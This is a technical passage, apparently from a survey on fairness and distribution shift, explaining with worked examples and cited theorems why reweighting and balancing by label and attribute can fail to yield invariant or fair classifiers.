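Joint balancing can fail even when only P(Z|Y) changes between training and use. It can fail in causal tasks because balancing can link the core features to the attribute. The other failures come from what the input contains, attributes left unbalanced, and gaps in the training data.

### A feature that mixes label and attribute

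Schrouff and colleagues give a small example of entanglement. The label Y and the attribute Z are independent fair coins, and the input X is 1 if either is 1. For instance, X could indicate a shadow on an X-ray, which either pneumonia (Y = 1) or an old scar (Z = 1) can produce. The data are already balanced, so joint balancing gives every patient a weight of 1 and changes nothing.

A patient without a shadow (X = 0) has neither pneumonia nor a scar, so the best prediction is 0. A patient with a shadow (X = 1) has pneumonia, a scar, or both. These three cases are equally likely and two include pneumonia, so the best prediction is 2/3. Every patient with a scar has a shadow, but only half of those without a scar do, so the average score is 2/3 for patients with a scar and 1/3 for patients without one.

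| Cell | Score | Error with a cut-off of 0.5 | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, scar | 2/3 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Pneumonia, no scar | 2/3 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Healthy, scar | 2/3 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Healthy, no scar | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of one half, the false-positive rate is 1 for patients with a scar and 0 for the rest. Demographic parity and equalized odds both fail on perfectly balanced data. Predictive parity also fails, because among patients with a shadow, half of those with a scar have pneumonia, while all of those without a scar do.

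The classifier isn't risk-invariant either. Its error rate is half the share of healthy patients who have a scar, so it is 25% on the balanced distribution Q and can range from 0 to 50% under correlation shift. Its logistic loss rises to 0.75 when every healthy patient has a scar. A classifier that ignored the X-ray and gave everyone a score of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, which is lower than the balanced classifier's loss when more than 89% of healthy patients have a scar.

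This example violates the sufficiency condition. The input has no core feature, so C can only be a constant, which predicts the label less well than X does. Corollary 4.3 also requires the rest of the input, N, to be unrelated to the label once the attribute is known. X belongs to N, but it equals Y among patients without a scar.

Noise narrows the gap between the groups without closing it. In the general version of the example, X = 1 with probability p if Y or Z is 1, and with probability q otherwise. The difference between the groups' average scores is then

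½ (p − q) [f(1) − f(0)],

which is zero only if X is useless for predicting the label. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the difference is 0.19 instead of 0.33.

A better training method would not help, because X equals Z among healthy patients. A classifier with the same logistic loss for healthy patients with and without scars must therefore give X = 1 and X = 0 the same score, which means ignoring the X-ray.

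### Independent overall, dependent given the input

The example shows why making Y and Z independent may not be enough. Y and Z are independent on Q, but they are dependent given the shadow X, because X is a collider. If a patient has a shadow, learning that they also have a scar lowers the chance of pneumonia from 2/3 to 1/2.

Puli and colleagues treat that dependence as the sign of a mixed feature. If knowing the attribute would improve a prediction made from X on balanced data, then X contains something whose relationship to the label depends on the attribute. They therefore require a classifier to predict from a representation r(X) that satisfies Y ⊥ Z | r(X) on Q.

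One example predicts a number instead of a class. Y is normally distributed with variance 1, and Z equals aY plus noise, where a sets the correlation. The input is two measurements, Y − Z and Y + Z, each with further noise. Adding them cancels Z and leaves 2Y plus noise, so the sum is a suitable r(X).

On Q, where a = 0, the best predictor from both measurements weights them unequally, so its output still depends on Z. Its mean squared error is 0.30 at a = 0, 0.44 at a = −1 and 1.21 at a = −4. The last is worse than always guessing the average, which would give an error of 1. The best predictor from the sum alone has an error of 0.33 at every value of a.

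The guarantee follows from Bayes' rule. If Y ⊥ Z | r on Q, then for any attribute value z that is possible given r,

Q(y|r) = Q(y|r,z) = P(y) P(r|y,z) / Σ_y′ P(y′) P(r|y′,z).

Everything on the right stays fixed under correlation shift. Let f be the predictor Q(Y|r), and let g be the predictor that ignores the input and gives each label its overall frequency. With logistic loss, the advantage of f over g on any member P′ of the family is

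R_P′(g) − R_P′(f) = Σ_y,z P′(y,z) KL[P(r|y,z) ‖ Σ_y′ P(y′) P(r|y′,z)] ≥ 0.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The representation therefore helps on average within every cell, and changing the cell sizes cannot make it harmful. In the scar example, by contrast, the shadow makes the prediction worse than guessing for healthy patients with a scar, so the classifier does worse than guessing overall in a population with enough of them.

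Many representations may satisfy the condition, including a constant one. Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues assumes that, given one suitable representation r* and Z, no other suitable representation adds information about the label. Under this assumption, r* has the lowest logistic loss of any suitable representation on every member of the family. It is also the most informative about the label on Q, so one can look for it using balanced data alone.

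Puli and colleagues base their method, nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD), on this theorem. NuRD first approximates Q, either by reweighting the data or by training a generative model of P(X|Y,Z) and using it to generate examples with independent labels and attributes. It then trains a representation and a classifier on the reweighted or generated data, with a penalty for dependence on Z.

The guarantee is weaker than risk invariance because it ensures only that the loss is no higher than that of guessing. The KL terms can differ between cells, so the loss may still vary with the correlation.

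The method loses the information in the mixed features. In the example with two measurements, this raises the error on Q only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.33. In the scar example, the method can do no better than guess, because the only representations of a single binary X are X itself, which fails the condition, and a constant.

NuRD also discards some information for a practical reason. A representation of the background alone is unrelated to the label on Q, so it satisfies Y ⊥ Z | r(X), and training can get stuck on this useless solution. Puli and colleagues therefore also require r(X) ⊥ Z. Together, the two requirements make Z independent of the pair (Y, r(X)). On balanced data this is equivalent to r(X) ⊥ Z | Y, the conditional independence that gives equalized odds, so the stricter version does have constant risk.

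Their Theorem 2 shows that the stricter requirement can greatly increase the loss. In its example, the input reveals the sign of Z and contains a clue to the label that is right 90% of the time when Z is negative and 50% of the time when Z is positive. The best predictor on Q uses the clue only when Z is negative, and its logistic loss is 0.33 for negative Z and 0.69 for positive Z. It uses the attribute only to determine how reliable the clue is. A representation that meets the stricter requirement must relate to the label in the same way for both signs of Z. Nothing in the input relates to the label when Z is positive, so the representation must also be uninformative about the label when Z is negative, and the loss is 0.69 for both signs.

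Whether this is acceptable depends on what Z is. Using a clue only in good light is sensible if Z is the lighting in a photograph, but if Z is a social group, the same predictor is accurate for one group and useless for the other.

### A second attribute that nobody balanced

Datasets usually contain several attributes that correlate with the label and with each other. Schrouff and colleagues consider a second attribute V that affects its own part of the input and shares unobserved causes with both Y and Z. Balancing on Z does not remove the link between V and Y. The part of the input that V affects belongs to N and is still related to Y given Z, so the first condition of Corollary 4.3 fails.

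Suppose that V = 1 means that staff used a portable scanner, which leaves a visible mark on the X-ray. After joint balancing on sex and diagnosis, let all four cells be the same size, and let the scanner's use vary as follows:

| Cell | X-rays with the mark | Error of "mark means pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|
| Women with pneumonia | 95% | 5% |
| Men with pneumonia | 75% | 25% |
| Healthy women | 25% | 25% |
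| Healthy men | 5% | 5% |

The mark agrees with the diagnosis 85% of the time. If the signs of the disease indicate the correct diagnosis 80% of the time and are unrelated to the scanner within each diagnosis, then the most accurate classifier on Q follows the mark whenever the mark and the signs disagree. Its true-positive rate is 95% for women and 75% for men, and its false-positive rate is 25% for women and 5% for men. Its error rate is 15% on Q, but ranges from 5% to 25% under correlation shift. This holds even if the X-ray shows no other trace of the patient's sex.

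If sex is also visible, the classifier can again improve its predictions by using it. Among patients with the mark, 79% of women and 94% of men have pneumonia, so sex helps predict the diagnosis once the scanner is known, although it doesn't on its own.

The relation between V and Z matters here. If staff used the portable scanner for 85% of sick patients and 15% of healthy ones, regardless of sex, the classifier's error would be 15% in every cell and would stay at 15% however the link between sex and diagnosis changed. The first condition of the corollary would still fail, but one could count the mark as part of C for this shift. The error would rise to 85% under a different shift, in which hospitals reversed their use of the scanner.

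Balancing on every known attribute means treating them as one combined attribute, with the weight

w(y,z,v) = P(y) P(z,v) / P(y,z,v).

Balancing on each attribute separately is not enough, because the label can be independent of each attribute but completely determined by the pair, as in the earlier example with three coins. With combined weights, the conditions of the corollary apply to the pair (Z,V), and every combination of label and attributes has to occur in the data. A binary label and ten binary attributes have 2,048 combinations. Schrouff and colleagues refer readers to methods by Kaur and colleagues (2023) and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2024) for data with several recorded attributes.

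Attributes that the dataset doesn't record are harder to handle. Schrouff and colleagues note that *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019) attributed the failure of balancing to reduce bias in image classifiers to such attributes. Puli, Joshi and colleagues prove in *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) that labels and inputs alone are not enough to solve the problem in general. For any learning algorithm, there is a correlation-shift family where the best classifier for Q is 90% accurate on every member, but the algorithm, given only X and Y from one member, does no better than chance on some other member.

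The proof uses two families that share the same distribution of X and Y. In a simple example, the input has two marks, each of which matches the label 90% of the time. In one family, the first mark is a sign of the disease and the second comes from the attribute. In the other family, the roles are reversed. The training data look the same in both. A classifier that follows the first mark is right 90% of the time in one family but can be wrong every time in the other, and no way of combining the two marks beats chance throughout both families.

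### Balancing only the classes

Class balancing, which leaves P(Z|Y) unchanged, can upset an attribute that was evenly distributed. Schrouff and colleagues give an example in which P(Y=1) = 1/4, P(Z=1|Y=1) = 1 and P(Z=1|Y=0) = 1/3. The share of examples with Z = 1 is

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2 before class balancing, and 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3 after it.

(One sentence of the paper gives 1/3 for the second figure, but its proof agrees with 2/3.)

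| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share with Z=1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Base rate when Z=1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Base rate when Z=0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation of Y and Z | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The gap between the groups' base rates grows from 50 to 75 percentage points, so the attribute becomes a better predictor of the label.

In general, class balancing with two labels changes the share of examples with Z = 1 by

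[1/2 − P(Y=1)] × [P(Z=1|Y=1) − P(Z=1|Y=0)].

Proposition A.1 gives a condition under which this change moves the attribute further from an even split. The condition holds when Y and Z are negatively correlated if Y = 1 and Z = 1 are both common or both rare, and when they are positively correlated if one is common and the other rare. The numerical example is a boundary case that the proposition does not strictly cover, because Z starts evenly split and any change makes it less even. When the correlation has the opposite sign, class balancing usually makes the attribute more even, as Schrouff and colleagues also found in simulations.

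Class weights don't change anything within a label, so the condition C ⊥ Z | Y still holds after class balancing on Schrouff and colleagues' anti-causal graph, although they say that balancing violates it. Sufficiency fails instead, because the attribute still predicts the label, and so do features that carry the attribute.

### Combinations that never occur

The class-balancing example also violates overlap, since no data point with Y = 1 has Z = 0. Weighting the other three cells by the usual formula leaves base rates of 25% for Z = 1 and 0% for Z = 0, and no other choice of positive weights makes Y and Z independent.

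The missing examples matter because rules that differ only in the empty cell fit the training data equally well. Suppose that only women in the training data have pneumonia and that the signs of the disease are unmistakable. Two rules then have zero training error under any weighting of the examples: "predict pneumonia if the signs are present" and "predict pneumonia if the signs are present and the patient is a woman". The second rule misses every man with pneumonia.

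Filling the empty cell requires new data or an assumption. Under the conditions of Corollary 4.3, the distribution in that cell would be P(C|Y=1) P(N|Z=0), which combines the signs of disease seen in sick women with the anatomy seen in healthy men. One could construct such examples if the two parts of the input were separable, but in an image they usually are not.

When the attribute takes very many values, nearly every cell is empty. Puli and colleagues use the border of an image as Z, to stand for background or scanner effects. Almost no two images have the same border, so nearly every group would contain one image, and discarding examples to equalize the cells is impossible. They instead train a model to estimate P(Y|Z) and weight each example by P(y)/P(y|z), which equals the usual joint-balancing weight.

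A flexible model can memorize the training data, which makes this procedure fail. The model then assigns probability 1 to every observed label, so the weights reduce to P(y) and the correlation remains. Puli and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data into parts and computing the weights for each part with a model trained on the others. They also warn that neural networks tend to produce overconfident probabilities, which distorts the weights even without memorization.

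### Words that should matter

Researchers disagree about which correlations to remove from language data. In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner and colleagues argued that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because context can reverse the meaning of any word. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tested this idea on an artificial grammar for restaurant reviews. Each sentence names a dish, followed by a verb phrase such as "is" or "isn't" and then an adjective. The sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective.

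A word can be correlated with the label without affecting it. If 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative, the dish predicts the sentiment. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" does not change the sentiment. Here the dish is an ordinary attribute Z, and joint balancing removes a correlation that a classifier doesn't need to predict sentiment.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose that these four kinds of sentence are equally common:

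| | Positive adjective ("delicious") | Negative adjective ("disappointing") |
|---|---|---|
| "is" | Positive | Negative |
| "isn't" | Negative | Positive |

Half of the sentences with "isn't" are positive, and so are half of those with "delicious". Neither word is correlated with the sentiment, but changing either one reverses it. A good classifier therefore has to use negation, even though the data are balanced with respect to it. A classifier that uses both words correctly makes no errors in any cell, so it is risk-invariant even though it uses the attribute. A logistic model that adds up a separate score for each word would learn to assign every sentence a 0.5 probability of being positive.

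Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use this contrast to classify features. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature changed. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review has a low probability of both, so it is irrelevant to the label. Negation has high necessity and low sufficiency, because one needs it to determine the label but can't determine the label from it alone.

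Joshi and colleagues expect balancing to give equal performance across the values of an irrelevant feature. They do not expect this for a necessary feature, because examples with the same label may call for different skills. For example, a positive review containing a double negative is harder to read than one that simply praises the film. Balancing may still help by giving rare combinations of label and feature more weight, but the classifier should not become invariant to the feature.

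They tested this with two features on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The features were irrelevant punctuation ("!!") that they had added and word overlap between the sentences, which they class as necessary. For each feature, they made the labels equally common at each value, then trained a language model on examples with one value and tested it on the other. Performance was similar across values for punctuation but very uneven for overlap. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially where the first sentence implied the second.

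This experiment shows that the two groups of sentence pairs require different knowledge, such as synonyms in one and facts about the world in the other. It is less direct evidence about joint balancing, because each model was trained on only one value of the feature. A model trained on a balanced mixture of the two groups could have learned both kinds of knowledge.

A second experiment did train models on data containing both values. Joshi and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could recover an attribute from a model's internal representation, using a compression score that is higher when recovery is easier. Balancing reduced the score for punctuation from 47.6 to 10.2 but barely changed the score for word overlap, which went from 3.5 to 3.6. When they removed word overlap from the representation, accuracy on the hardest examples fell sharply. Recovering an attribute from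 a model trained on balanced data therefore does not by itself show that balancing failed.

Joshi and colleagues object to Gardner and colleagues' view because they think a model should rely on a necessary word. A defender can reply that Gardner and colleagues' view is about what one can infer from a word alone. Eisenstein points out that a word that is uninformative alone can be informative in combination. In the four-way table, the classifier has to use "isn't" to do better than chance.

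The defender can also argue from correlation shift. Suppose that 10% of sentences contain a negation, among positive and negative reviews alike. A classifier that uses only the adjective is right 90% of the time. If the share of negated sentences rises to half, its accuracy falls to 50%. Balancing on the adjective would protect against this by giving each negated sentence nine times the weight of a plain one.

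Doing the same for every word is harder. To keep any single part of the sentence from predicting the sentiment in Eisenstein's grammar, the dishes must be balanced and negation must appear in exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones. A larger grammar adds more constraints. Joshi and colleagues also cite Schwartz and Stanovsky's (2022) argument that balancing one feature may unbalance others. Eisenstein concludes that choosing which correlations to remove takes knowledge of the task, and he would start with words that predict the label but could be replaced without changing it.

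## Theory of finite samples and trained networks

The proofs so far concern the classifier with the lowest risk on the balanced distribution Q. A trained classifier comes from a finite sample, a particular kind of model and a training procedure that finds one of many solutions. Each of these can make its predictions depend on the attribute.

### From the ideal predictor to a fitted model

Let f*(X) = E_Q[Y|X] be the ideal predictor, and suppose that the population conditions hold, so that f* depends only on the core features C and is risk-invariant. Proposition 4.4 of Schrouff and colleagues states that a fitted model f̂ is nearly invariant if it is nearly ideal on the whole shift family. If every P′ in the family satisfies

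|E_P′[Y|f̂(X)] − E_P′[Y|C]| ≤ ε/2,

then the risks of f̂ on any two members differ by at most ε. The proof goes through f*, which has the same risk on P′ and P″:

|R_P′(f̂) − R_P″(f̂)| ≤ |R_P′(f̂) − R_P′(f*)| + |R_P″(f*) − R_P″(f̂)|.

It then bounds each term on the right by ε/2. This last step needs two assumptions that the proposition leaves out.

One requirement is that the score f̂(X) itself must be close to f*(X). The stated premise only concerns what someone could infer from the score. Suppose the signs of pneumonia determine the diagnosis, and a network gives sick women a score of 0.9, sick men 0.6 and healthy patients 0.1. Someone could infer the diagnosis perfectly from the score, so the premise holds with ε = 0. But the squared error is 0.01 for sick women and 0.16 for sick men, so the risk changes with the share of women among the sick.

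A small change in the score must also cause only a small change in the loss. If f̂ is always within δ of f*, and the loss changes by at most L times the change in the score (a Lipschitz condition), then the risks differ by at most 2Lδ. For squared error and scores between 0 and 1, L is 2. The logistic loss has no such L, because it grows without limit as the score for the true label approaches zero. For example, lowering a sick patient's score from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 0.69 to the loss. Restricting scores to between 0.05 and 0.95 gives L = 20. For yes-or-no predictions, the difference in risk depends on how many patients have an ideal score near the cut-off.

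The model must also be close to f* in every label-attribute cell, because the family includes distributions in which all examples with a given label have the same attribute value. In the earlier table, where attribute and label agree 90% of the time, the average deviation on the training distribution could be only 0.02 even if the deviation were 0.4 in a cell with 5% of the examples. On Q that cell has 25% of the weight, so the same deviation would raise the average to 0.1 and be easier to detect.

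Balancing therefore gives the right weight to each kind of error, but it can't ensure that training finds f*. Schrouff and colleagues write the model as f̂(X) = h(W), where W is an internal representation and h is a simple function, such as the last layer of a network. To reach f*, h must be able to remove whatever W contains about the rest of the input. If W is the single number C + N, where N is an attribute feature, no choice of h can recover C. If W also contains C − N, a linear h can add the two numbers and cancel N. Balancing changes the weight of each example but doesn't determine which representation the network learns. This matters most when someone retrains only the last layer on balanced data.

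### The variance that weights add

A few heavily weighted examples make an average noisy. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average with the same variance, if the losses vary equally within every cell. In the earlier table, 900 examples have a weight of 0.556 and 100 have a weight of 5. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 2,778, so the effective sample size is 360.

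When both labels and both attribute values are equally common, and attribute and label agree with probability a, weighting gives an effective sample size of 4a(1 − a)n. Discarding examples until the cells are equal in size leaves 2(1 − a)n examples.

| Agreement of attribute and label | Effective size with weights, from 1,000 | Examples left after discarding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 840 | 600 |
| 0.9 | 360 | 200 |
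| 0.99 | 40 | 20 |

Weighting always does better than discarding by this measure. The advantage is never more than a factor of two when the labels are evenly split, but it can be larger when they are uneven. In Makar and D'Amour's X-ray sample, weighting gives an effective size of about 40% of the original, while discarding leaves 15%.

Neither method adds information about the rare cells. With 50 examples in a cell and a true error rate of 20%, the standard error of the estimated rate is 5.7 percentage points, whatever weight those examples receive. Risk invariance requires equal risks across cells with the same label, so the smallest cells limit how well anyone can achieve or check it.

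### A structural gap and a learning gap

Makar and colleagues separate this sampling problem from the problem of shift. Let R̂_w(f) be the weighted average loss on the training sample. Then

R_P′(f) − R̂_w(f) = [R_P′(f) − R_Q(f)] + [R_Q(f) − R̂_w(f)].

The first bracket is the structural gap, the change in risk when the correlation moves away from independence. The second is the learning gap, the difference between the true risk on Q and its estimate from the sample. Makar and colleagues argue that penalizing dependence between W and Z on the weighted data narrows both gaps.

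Their Proposition 2 shows that the structural gap is less than 2τ if the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two groups' representations on Q is at most τ. The result assumes that the label is a function of W and that the MMD's function class includes the loss for each label. If the label were not a function of W, differences between the groups could cancel across labels, as they do for the sign of pneumonia that is right for 90% of women and 60% of men. This first assumption is strong, since it fails whenever the input leaves some doubt about the label.

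For the learning gap, they analyse linear models with a parameter vector θ of length at most A. Let Δ be the difference between the two groups' average inputs on Q. The penalty limits the component of θ along Δ to τ/‖Δ‖, so the model can make little use of the direction that separates the groups. Let B₁ be the largest size of an input along Δ, and B₂ the largest size in the remaining directions. The bounds on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, are

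A√(B₁² + B₂²)/√n without the penalty, and (A B₂ + τ B₁/‖Δ‖)/√n with it.

If A = 1, B₁ = 3, B₂ = 1 and τ = 0, the penalty reduces the bound from 3.2/√n to 1/√n, the same reduction as from ten times as much data. The reduction is largest when the attribute accounts for most of the variation in the input, as a background does in many photographs. These are upper bounds for data drawn from Q itself, so comparing them suggests a likely benefit but doesn't measure it. Makar and colleagues also derive a bound for weighted data, and that bound rises with the complexity of the class too.

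In the anti-causal graph, the best risk-invariant classifier satisfies the marginal condition on Q, so even a penalty with τ = 0 does not exclude it (Proposition 3). The penalty therefore avoids the bias that restricting a model usually introduces. Without the weights, a strict penalty would exclude that classifier.

A flexible network can make the estimated penalty small on the training examples without making it small on new data. Makar and colleagues therefore compute the weighted MMD on held-out data, reject every model for which it differs significantly from zero, and choose the most accurate of the rest.

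### Why weights fade when a model fits every example

Weighting examples gives a larger effective sample size than discarding them, but this measure describes averages for a fixed classifier. A large network can fit every training example, and the weights may then have little effect on which classifier training produces.

The setting is a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss on data it can separate perfectly. An example's margin is its log-odds score, signed so that it is positive when the prediction is correct.

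1. Once every margin is positive, multiplying all the parameters by a constant greater than one increases every margin and lowers the loss. No finite set of parameters is best, so the parameters keep growing.
2. For a large margin m, the loss of an example with weight w is close to w e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − log w)). The weight therefore acts like a fixed reduction in the margin.
3. In the earlier table, the weights differ by a factor of nine, which corresponds to a difference of log 9 ≈ 2.2 in the margin. That is a lot when margins are around 1 and very little when they are around 100.
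4. As the margins grow, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the loss, whatever their weights. The boundary approaches the max-margin separator, the one whose distance from the nearest examples is greatest.
5. That separator depends only on where the examples lie. Weighting or duplicating an example leaves its location unchanged, but discarding examples can remove the ones that hold the boundary in place.

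Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for linear models trained by gradient descent on separable data. After t steps, the distance between the direction of the parameters and the max-margin direction is at most of order

[log n + KL(p*‖w) + M] / (γ* log t),

where γ* is the largest achievable margin and the weights lie between 1/M and M before normalization. The vector p* describes how much each example contributes to the max-margin solution. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect the speed of convergence and not the destination. But log t grows very slowly. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound, so weights can still matter in a network that someone trains for a realistic time.

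If no linear boundary separates the data, the weights permanently affect the part of the solution that deals with the inseparable examples. Xu and colleagues also show that, if the explicit penalty on parameter size is vanishingly small, the parameters of certain neural networks grow without limit under any bounded weights. A substantial penalty stops this growth and so preserves some of the weights' effect.

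Experiments on ordinary networks prompted this theory. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Models with the same class weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time, so changing the class weights affected the predictions no more than changing the starting point did.

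A penalty on the squared size of the parameters restored some of the effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals during training, but dropout, which switches off random units, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the penalty determines how much the importance weights count, and the theory of importance weighting gives no rule for choosing that strength. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of these experiments and reached the same conclusion. Both papers weighted classes rather than label-attribute cells, but the argument about margins applies to any fixed weights.

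Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that making models larger than necessary to fit the training data could raise their error on minority groups even as average error fell. They observed this in simulations and on two image datasets. Discarding majority examples prevented the problem, but giving the minority more weight did not. Based on their analysis of a linear model, they attribute the problem to a bias toward solutions that memorize fewer examples.

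The earlier worked example shows how such a preference could operate. The core feature matches the label 80% of the time, and the attribute feature matches it 86% of the time. In 1,000 examples, a model that follows the core feature has to memorize about 200 exceptions, while one that follows the attribute feature has to memorize about 140. Reweighting the examples doesn't change these counts. Discarding examples to leave 50 in each cell gives the core feature about 40 exceptions and the attribute feature about 100, so the preference now favours the core feature.

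### How much the discarded data were worth

Two theoretical papers explain why discarding 800 of 1,000 examples may do little harm. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2022) considers two labels, one rarer than the other in training but both equally common in the test. The input is a single number between 0 and 1, and its density within each label may be any function that doesn't change too abruptly. The paper proves that no method's worst-case excess risk can shrink faster than n_min^(−1/3), where n_min is the number of training examples with the rarer label. Discarding the surplus and fitting a simple histogram classifier achieves this rate. Halving the worst-case excess risk therefore takes about eight times as many examples of the rarer label, and adding examples of the more common one doesn't improve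 the rate.

They prove a similar result for two groups that have the same P(Y|X) but whose inputs overlap little. If the inputs overlap a lot, data from the larger group helps the model learn about the smaller one, so discarding it can be wasteful. Neither setting is correlation shift, so the results apply to joint balancing only by analogy. The results are also consistent with weighting giving a larger effective sample size, since a minimax rate ignores constant factors such as the 1.8 in the table.

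In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) explain when discarding data works better than using all of it. They apply extreme value theory, which describes the largest and smallest values in a sample, to linear classifiers. In one dimension, the max-margin boundary lies halfway between the closest examples of the two classes. A class with more examples tends to have more extreme outliers, which push the boundary towards the smaller class.

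Class imbalance moves the boundary by an amount that depends on the tails of the distribution. With 450 examples in one class, 50 in the other and exponential tails, the boundary moves by ½ log 9 ≈ 1.1 times the scale of the noise, and this shift stays the same as the sample grows at a fixed ratio. With normal noise, the shift is about 0.4 standard deviations and slowly shrinks as the sample grows. With tails heavier than exponential, it grows with the sample. Discarding examples to equalize the classes restores the symmetry, so it helps most when the tails are heavy and the two classes have similar shapes.

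### Weights short of full balance

Even when weights do affect the classifier, full correction may add more variance than it removes bias. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, analyse this trade-off for a change in the mix of groups. They assume that P(X,Y|Z) stays fixed, that the future share π of group 1 is known, and that the loss is smooth and convex with a regularizer that gives a unique solution. If training gives group 1 a total weight of λ, they bound the excess risk on the future population by

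C_bias (λ − π)² + C_var [λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀],

where n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes. The first term is the cost of training for the wrong mix, and the second is the cost of noisy estimates. The minimum lies at

λ* = (1 − γ)π + γπ̂, with γ = b/(C_bias + b) and b = C_var(1/n₀ + 1/n₁),

where π̂ is the group's share of the training data. The best weight therefore lies between no correction and full correction, and moves towards full correction as both groups grow. (The paper's proof omits a first-order term, because the best model for λ does not minimize the risk for π. Bounding the distance between parameters instead repairs the argument for the regularized risk. It doubles both constants and leaves λ* unchanged.)

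In a simulation with 2,000 examples, a training share of 10% and a future share of 50%, the best weight was about 0.30. The logistic loss was 0.542 at that weight, 0.556 with full weighting and 0.551 with no weighting. The standard deviations across runs were about 0.04, so the practical gain was small.

Asiaee and Aryan also warn that a poor baseline can make it look as if fairness doesn't reduce accuracy. On census data with 1,000 examples, 5% of them women, a model with a demographic-parity penalty was 76.2% accurate on an evenly mixed population. This was better than ordinary training, at 74.8%, but worse than training with partial weights, at 77.5%. The 74.8% is hard to reconcile with another of their experiments, in which ordinary training on the same number of examples, only 1% of them women, was 82.3% accurate.

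The argument for partial weights applies when the target is known and the goal is low average risk there. Someone who balances against an unknown correlation needs a classifier that still works if the correlation changes. In the earlier table, weighting halfway to balance instead of fully would raise the effective sample size from 360 to 692, but attribute and label would still agree 70% of the time in the weighted data. If the correlation reversed, a classifier trained on such data would do much worse than the balanced one, even with unlimited data.

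### Filling the cells with synthetic examples

Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, study an alternative to weighting and discarding, in which a generative model adds artificial examples until every cell is as large as the largest. As with other equal-cell methods, the resulting data need not match Q. Unlike copies of existing examples, new points can move a max-margin boundary.

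Theorem 3 gives conditions under which full balance reduces the gap in true-positive rates, the paper's measure of equal opportunity. The theorem requires that the disadvantaged group have the lower base rate and remain the smaller group after base rates are equalized, and that its positive examples be concentrated just below the original decision boundary. The guaranteed reduction has separate contributions from equalizing base rates, group sizes and labels, minus a term for errors in the synthetic data.

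Theorem 5 describes what happens with a finite sample. Let n be the number of real examples and d the number of model parameters. Under regularity conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained classifier's gap differs from that of the best model in its class for perfectly balanced data by at most

C₁ [√(d(d log(3n) + log(8d/δ))/n) + ε_mix] + C₂ ε_syn.

Here ε_syn measures the generator's error, giving the most weight to the cells that need the most synthetic examples, and ε_mix is a smaller term from chance variation in the cell sizes. Theorem 6 shows that no method can improve on the rate n^(−1/2) across all the distributions considered. This lower bound holds the cell probabilities fixed, so it doesn't describe what happens as a cell becomes rarer.

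Ma and colleagues point out that even the ideal balanced model can still have a gap, because full balance leaves the distribution within each cell unchanged. In the example where the sign of pneumonia is right for 90% of women and 60% of men, more data would only bring a trained classifier's gap closer to 30 points.

Poor synthetic data add their own error. In the earlier table, each rare cell would need 400 synthetic examples alongside its 50 real ones. Suppose the generator's distribution in each rare cell is at a total variation distance of 0.1 from the real one, so that the probability of an event can differ by up to ten percentage points between the two. Then ε_syn is about 0.044. Theorem 4 allows the error rate on balanced data to exceed the best possible by twice that, or about nine percentage points.

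Full balance may be neither the fairest nor the most accurate choice, so Ma and colleagues propose a method that tries different amounts of synthetic data in each cell. It picks the amounts with the smallest estimated gap in true-positive rates, while limiting the loss of accuracy. The guarantee for this choice depends on the size of the smallest cell in any training or validation split, so rare cells still limit how strong it is.

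### Stable features that are hard to find

More data and better balance may not be enough if no practical algorithm can find the core features. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study methods that receive data from several environments and must discover which features have a stable relation to the label. These methods don't use a recorded attribute, and the paper doesn't analyse balancing.

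Their statistical results assume normally distributed data with d dimensions, of which an unknown k-dimensional subspace is stable. With E environments, n examples in each, and enough variation between environments, the smallest achievable squared error in locating that subspace is of order k(d − k)/(nE). In a more specific model, where the label shifts the unstable features by a different amount in each environment, recovery becomes possible once n exceeds a threshold proportional to

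k(d − k)/(E s²),

where s measures how much those shifts differ. Doubling the differences cuts the required sample by a factor of four. If the shifts are the same everywhere, no amount of data identifies the stable subspace. The threshold also requires the environments to vary in every unstable direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments. With 20 dimensions and four stable ones, that means 17.

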